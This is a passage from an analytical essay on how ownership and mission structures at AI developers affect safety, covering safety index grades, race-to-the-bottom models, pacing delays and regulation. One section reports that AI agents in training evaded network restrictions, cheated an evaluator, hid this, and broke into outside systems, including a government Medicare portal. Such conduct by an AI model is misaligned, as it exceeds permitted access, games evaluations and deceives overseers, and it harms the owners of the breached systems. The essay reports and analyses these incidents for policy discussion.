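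| Microsoft | Outside shareholders | The same shareholders, with one vote per share | No |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng | Liang | None known |

Of these companies, only Microsoft has a board that dispersed shareholders could replace on their own. At the others, if a mission guardian doesn't have control, a founder usually does.

Musk has the most control. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it went public in June, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that the listing would leave him with more than 82%. His class of shares also elects most of the directors, regardless of the overall vote (Fortune, 2026). The law professor Ann Lipton argues in *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026) that Musk has removed shareholders' three strongest checks on a chief executive, including their votes.

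Liang has arranged something similar at DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. Investors in its first outside funding round had to put their money into a partnership he manages, and only a Chinese state fund got votes, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. Sacra reports that Liang supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself, so he has far more of his own money at stake than the founder with a 2% share in the earlier example.

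### DeepMind asks Google for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis, wanted an ethics board and a promise that Google would keep their technology out of weapons. They then spent years negotiating for more legal independence because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-style legal structure, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021).

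Google ended the talks with DeepMind in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with because they had already sold the company and relied on Google to cover its losses, which were £477 million in 2019 alone. Anthropic created its trust while it still had something to offer investors.

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. In 2025 the company dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal after trying for months to change the company's position, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

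An independent DeepMind might have refused the Pentagon, but that is far from certain, because Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that dropped the weapons promise. OpenAI signed a similar deal even though a nonprofit controlled it. So did xAI and Microsoft, which had no nonprofit in control. Of these companies, only Anthropic refused, and its chief executive led the refusal.

### xAI drops its public benefit status

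Musk founded xAI in 2023 and registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation by May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, has since acquired xAI.

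Removing the legal purpose probably made little difference to how xAI treated safety, since Musk was in charge before and after. But it shows that a legal purpose does little to restrain someone who can remove it. OpenAI couldn't drop its mission as easily, because two attorneys general had the power to object. Anthropic's founders would need board approval to drop theirs, and the trust elects a majority of the board.

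### How the companies score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. The table gives the results for every company in the first table except Microsoft, which the Index does not cover.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
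|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

The two mission-bound companies rank first and second of the six, which would happen one time in 15 if the order were random. They average 2.47 points and the other four average 1.11, a gap of 1.36. But the companies without a mission also differ widely from each other. Google DeepMind and xAI, which both belong to founder-controlled companies, are also 1.36 points apart. OpenAI's score is closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's.

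Part of the lead is circular, because one governance indicator gives companies credit for having enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, whether or not those commitments change how they behave. The letter grades in the five areas other than governance average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic still leads, but OpenAI's advantage over Google DeepMind nearly disappears.

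### Promises, tests and laws

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they look for and how they will respond. Reviewers thought Anthropic's was the most detailed. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had not said who makes that decision.

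Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This is probably the most important evidence on mission guardians. They should be best at protecting promises like these, because a pause can cost investors a lot of money, but the promises at Anthropic and OpenAI held up no better than those at Google and Meta. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

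The record on outside testing is also mixed. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because it used a wide range of outside testers. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers, which makes those testers less independent. A reviewer found that Anthropic had no independent audit and little outside testing. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The June grades predate both commitments.

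The two mission-bound companies differ most on legislation. Reviewers described Anthropic's approach to safety laws as generally positive. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. They also noted its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. Lobbying is one of the areas where OpenAI's mission doesn't automatically take precedence. Google DeepMind was "largely uncooperative on policy", while xAI was mostly silent apart from Musk's personal support for an earlier California bill.

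Anthropic also got the best grade for current harms, though reviewers criticised its military work. They cited a reported link between its model and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei, the chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a human had made the final decision. If he doesn't know, the trustees are unlikely to know either. xAI failed on current harms after users got its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

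### OpenAI publishes its failures

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune.

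After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The totals, 19 cases at OpenAI and four at Anthropic, are not a reliable measure of whose agents are more dangerous, because the companies ran different tests and Anthropic was looking for one kind of incident.

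Openness can also make a company look worse than a secretive rival. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One detects ten and publishes all of them. The other detects two and publishes one. A ranking by published incidents would make the second company look much safer, although it detects fewer of its incidents and publishes a smaller share of those it detects.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing, but it wasn't always prompt. One of its agents breached an Australian government Medicare portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported. Incidents with outside victims are hard to keep quiet for long, so disclosure may have been the safest choice for OpenAI's reputation as well as the most responsible one. It is not publicly known whether the foundation had any part in the decision.

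### Is it the structure or the people?

Six companies are too few to separate the effect of a mission from the effects of their other differences. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted a more cautious company, and then designed a structure to match. They might have behaved much the same way at an ordinary corporation. Musk also set up xAI as a public benefit corporation, and it later came near the bottom of the Index, which suggests that the founder's priorities matter more than the legal form.

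The grades depend on how much companies publish as well as how safe they are. Companies earn credit for answering the Institute's survey, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer it. The Institute can't verify what companies report, and it has little information about, for example, how well they protect their models from theft. It warned its reviewers that Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary policies partly because they are guided by government rules. The Institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and one of its indicators is whether companies endorsed a statement the Institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence.

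Better evidence would come from a company that changed its people but kept its structure. Google DeepMind may soon provide some. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this, saying the laboratory would keep separate leadership and its freedom in research.

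The June grades provide a baseline. If Google DeepMind now tests or publishes less while Alphabet's owners stay the same, that would suggest Hassabis had been protecting its standards. But Google had missed several release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model and lost prominent researchers, so it might have cut corners under Hassabis too. Anthropic will face a similar test once enough of its founders have left that the group loses its controlling share.

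A company that changed its structure under the same leader would also offer a useful comparison. xAI did so when it dropped its benefit status in 2024, but the Institute published its first Index months later, in December, so there are no grades from before the change.

The most direct evidence would be a case where a guardian stopped a release that managers wanted, but no guardian at OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known to have done so. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. They would also count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

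Companies can test this power before a real emergency. An outside evaluator could give Anthropic's safety staff an invented but alarming test result, then record how long it took to reach the trustees and whether they could get a planned release stopped. A drill could reveal that the warning never reaches the trustees, though it would not show whether they would resist pressure to release with billions of dollars at stake.

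## How much can ownership achieve when rivals compete and the law sets the floor?

Even if Anthropic's trustees passed such a drill, they could stop only Anthropic's releases. Another developer might release a similar model a few months later, and an accident at a rival would hurt the public just as much. What a careful owner can achieve therefore depends on how rivals respond and on the rules that all developers must follow.

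### A race in which caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

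A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies each have an enmity of 1. Each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's. If both choose the same safety level s, a company that lowers its own by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by about x. Winning is worth s, so it gains about sx. But it also adds x to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses x/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = 0.5, so both companies choose that level, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

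Now suppose a mission guardian takes over one company and raises its safety to 0.7. It wins only if its capability is more than 0.2 above its rival's, so its chance of winning drops from 50% to 32%. If the rival stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster is

0.32 × 0.3 + 0.68 × 0.5 ≈ 0.44

The chance of disaster would have been 40% if the careful company had kept an even chance of winning, so losing ground removes more than a third of the benefit. But the rival may not keep its safety level at 0.5. If it sees that its competitor has become more careful, its best choice rises to about 0.62, because it can be safer without falling behind, and the chance of disaster is then about 34%. Even in this bleak model, one company's caution helps, and it helps most when rivals can see it and believe it will last. The effect is weaker with more companies, because the others still have to race each other.

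The danger also depends on what companies know. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by an amount d. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second company must cut its own safety to just under s − d, so winning would be worth just under s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The second company overtakes if s − d is larger, which happens when s is above d/e. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety no higher than its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety can be at most 0.2, which means at least an 80% chance of disaster.

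The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

| | Two companies, enmity 1 | Five companies, enmity 1 | Two companies, enmity 0.5 | Five companies, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any company's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody knows every company's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Ownership matters here mainly because it affects enmity, meaning how much a developer or its investors mind a rival winning. An investor with shares in only one developer loses when a rival wins, while a universal owner with shares in several loses much less. If OpenAI kept its promise to help another safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, that would amount to low enmity. But a mission can also increase enmity, because people who believe that only they can be trusted with the technology will be desperate not to lose.

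The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes one race, one winner and one moment of danger, whereas real developers release many systems and can learn from small accidents. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who can penalize recklessness before anyone wins.

### How much time does one company's delay buy?

American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

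The estimate is so small because it assumes that Anthropic delays only pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, and continues the rest of its research. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Stricter measures would cause longer delays. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's model to such a waiting period. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers limiting the share of computing power that developers devote to making models more capable.

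| Measure | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model in research | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
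| Wait 60–90 days | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | Lifland |
| Wait 60 days | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap capabilities research at 15% of computing from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI begins about a year later | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period delays developers less than one might expect because they can keep working with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates all rely on the AI Futures Project's work, so they aren't independent, and they are very uncertain. They also measure only time, and the security and alignment work that Anthropic planned for the six weeks could be valuable even if the wait didn't delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland doubts that this work would be enough, since he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

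### Can a careful leader pull the others along?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its reports on risk can help the public judge the whole industry. He also asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

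Some recent events fit this account. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would agree not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). But OpenAI had recently had serious incidents of its own, so it might have acted without Anthropic's example. The companies' retreat from their promises to pause suggests that bad examples can spread too.

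Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence is not worth the acceleration, because Anthropic's standards are still far too low and a company can set an example from second place. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended a plan in which careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the broader objection that this amounts to open racing, since anyone who thinks of themselves as the good side can use the argument to accelerate.

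Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, defends keeping a lead because precautions take money and time, and because the companies behind would catch up if the leaders paused. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post.) Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a way around this. A developer could stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and start again if nobody followed. This limits what the company can lose and gives rivals the visible sign of caution that helped in the two-company example. But it would be hard to judge whether rivals had really followed, and a company losing customers would be tempted to decide that they had not.

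### Bills that arrive during a pause

A developer that slows down still has to pay for the computers it ordered. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments and $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic's revenue has been growing very quickly, but to meet these commitments it needs the growth to continue.

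Some suppliers also provide money on terms that reward expansion. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock in stages, as delivery and deployment of its chips reached agreed milestones, according to Zinner. If Anthropic deployed the chips more slowly, it would get the money later. Google had offered another $20 billion, subject to conditions. When Anthropic went public, Google paid $10 billion and AMD paid $2.5 billion of these sums early. Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions for that money, but it has $12.5 billion less to draw on later.

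Google and AMD were two of seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock in the private sale alongside Anthropic's IPO. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. They got no general votes, but a supplier with shares gains both when Anthropic buys more from it and when the share price rises, so it has more reason than an ordinary shareholder to want expansion. A foundation or a workers' cooperative that had signed the same contracts for chips and computing capacity would still owe the same money.

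However, a developer that slows its research can use the freed computing to serve customers. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a developer uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Their proposal would cut the research share to 19% and raise the customer share to 51%. With enough demand, the change would bring in more money at first, but the company could later lose customers to rivals with newer models. A law that slowed every developer would remove most of that danger, so the slowdown would cost each company much less.

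### Rules that bind every owner

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies competing for customers and investment should not police themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei also wants legislation, and several American states already have some.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

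These laws address hidden knowledge, which let DuPont pollute for years and left Boeing's directors uninformed. They are weaker against externalities, because a risk that falls on outsiders may still be profitable to take after the company discloses it. RAISE's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter. In Shapira and Zingales's formula, a penalty that small barely affects a company's decision unless publicity adds to it.

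Companies can also misreport their own risks, as METR thought Anthropic had done in August. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits don't start until 2028. Audits also help only if someone acts on them, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators today can inspect and warn but can't stop anything.

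The federal government can restrict the release of models from competing companies. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

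A government that can hold back every developer's models could keep careful developers from losing ground to less careful rivals. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the arrangement, so outsiders can't tell whether it holds every developer to the same standard. The administration had also tried to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, which shows that officials may have aims besides safety. And tests before release can come too late, since OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during internal training and testing. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block but would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

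### Making companies and their investors pay

Lawsuits can turn harm to other people into a cost for the company. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes helped with suicide or violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says its protections for young people lead the industry.

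These cases have identifiable victims and a defendant that can afford to pay. Liability works badly when either is missing, as DuPont's long escape from liability and the problem of limited liability show. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) proposes stricter rules. At first, a company whose AI hurt someone would have to pay even if the victim couldn't prove carelessness. If a subsidiary couldn't cover the damage, its parent would have to, and if no company in the chain could, the individual investors would.

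Making investors pay for harm beyond the company's value would give them a reason to care about it. In the worked example, someone with a millionth of the $100 billion company's shares now risks $100,000. Under Strine's rule they could owe another $900,000 towards the $1,000 billion of harm, so they would have good reason to want the full $4.6 billion spent on safety. But few savers would buy shares on those terms, and courts would struggle to collect from millions of them. Developers might turn to investors who were too poor to pay or lived where the courts couldn't reach them. Nor would any such rule help after a disaster that left nobody to sue.

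Insurance could spread the cost in advance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the owners of American reactors to carry insurance, and makes all of them contribute if an accident at one reactor exceeds its cover, so each owner has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. A similar pool for AI developers would reduce the gap between one company's losses and the industry's. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a premium, and they would face Shavell's problem of observing each company's precautions. Price-Anderson also caps the industry's liability, so losses above the cap fall on people outside the industry.

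### Who should set the rules?

Strine thinks history shows that AI developers shouldn't simply be trusted. Companies profited from tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol, opioids and PFAS, the group of chemicals that includes DuPont's PFOA. Their shareholders often recovered far more than they had invested, while the public never got full compensation. He compares competition to a football match with a poor referee, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. Better directors alone wouldn't solve that. Because AI can cross borders easily, he also wants the richer democracies to agree on rules, so that companies can't choose the country with the most lenient ones.

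A list of notorious products shows that boards can fail for decades, but not how often they do, because it leaves out technologies that companies introduced safely. Regulators also failed in several of these cases, and Boeing's crashes happened in one of the most closely regulated industries in the world. The record of American reactors is better evidence for Strine's view, because profit and safety seemed to coexist under a regulator that could close a plant.

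Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI. He proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. Because developers now update their models almost weekly, the certifiers would examine the whole company rather than each model. They would also compete to find better methods.

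This could bring technical knowledge into oversight faster than a government agency could hire it. But developers would choose their certifiers, who might compete by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards, and the government would supervise the certifiers, but Boeing's employees faced similar pressure when they checked the company's designs for the FAA. The protection from lawsuits is also a real concession, because it could remove the threat that made shareholders in the worked example spend $2.3 billion on safety. The certifier would then have to demand at least as much. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that complying with safety laws should not shield companies from liability, and that liability alone isn't enough.

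Developers also try to influence the rules that bind them. According to The AI Daily Brief, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, and OpenAI signed it after a short delay but Anthropic did not. Days later, more than 1,100 AI workers asked the government to help pace development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their request. Amodei wants a federal law that leaves states free to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. Large companies may be able to afford new rules more easily than small ones, so a large company's support for regulation can serve its owners even when it is sincere.

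Public ownership would remove private investors. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies form a partnership with companies to train the most advanced models. He thinks this partnership would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or a single country. It would also reduce the number of competitors, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend. But NASA had no shareholders and still launched Challenger under pressure to meet a schedule. A government that owned the main developer might also hesitate to regulate it strictly, and China would remain a rival.

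Belfield would therefore add an international inspection agency and let only countries with certified regulation import advanced chips. This may be enforceable because many steps in making the chips each depend on one to three companies. Enforcement would become harder if developers learned to train powerful models with much less computing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The agreement would include verification because neither country trusts the other. Such limits would apply whether a founder, a foundation or a state owned the developer. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, and Strine doubts that anyone can stop AI's progress, given how hard it has been to limit nuclear weapons. So far the two governments have agreed on much less, including a hotline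 for reporting AI incidents.
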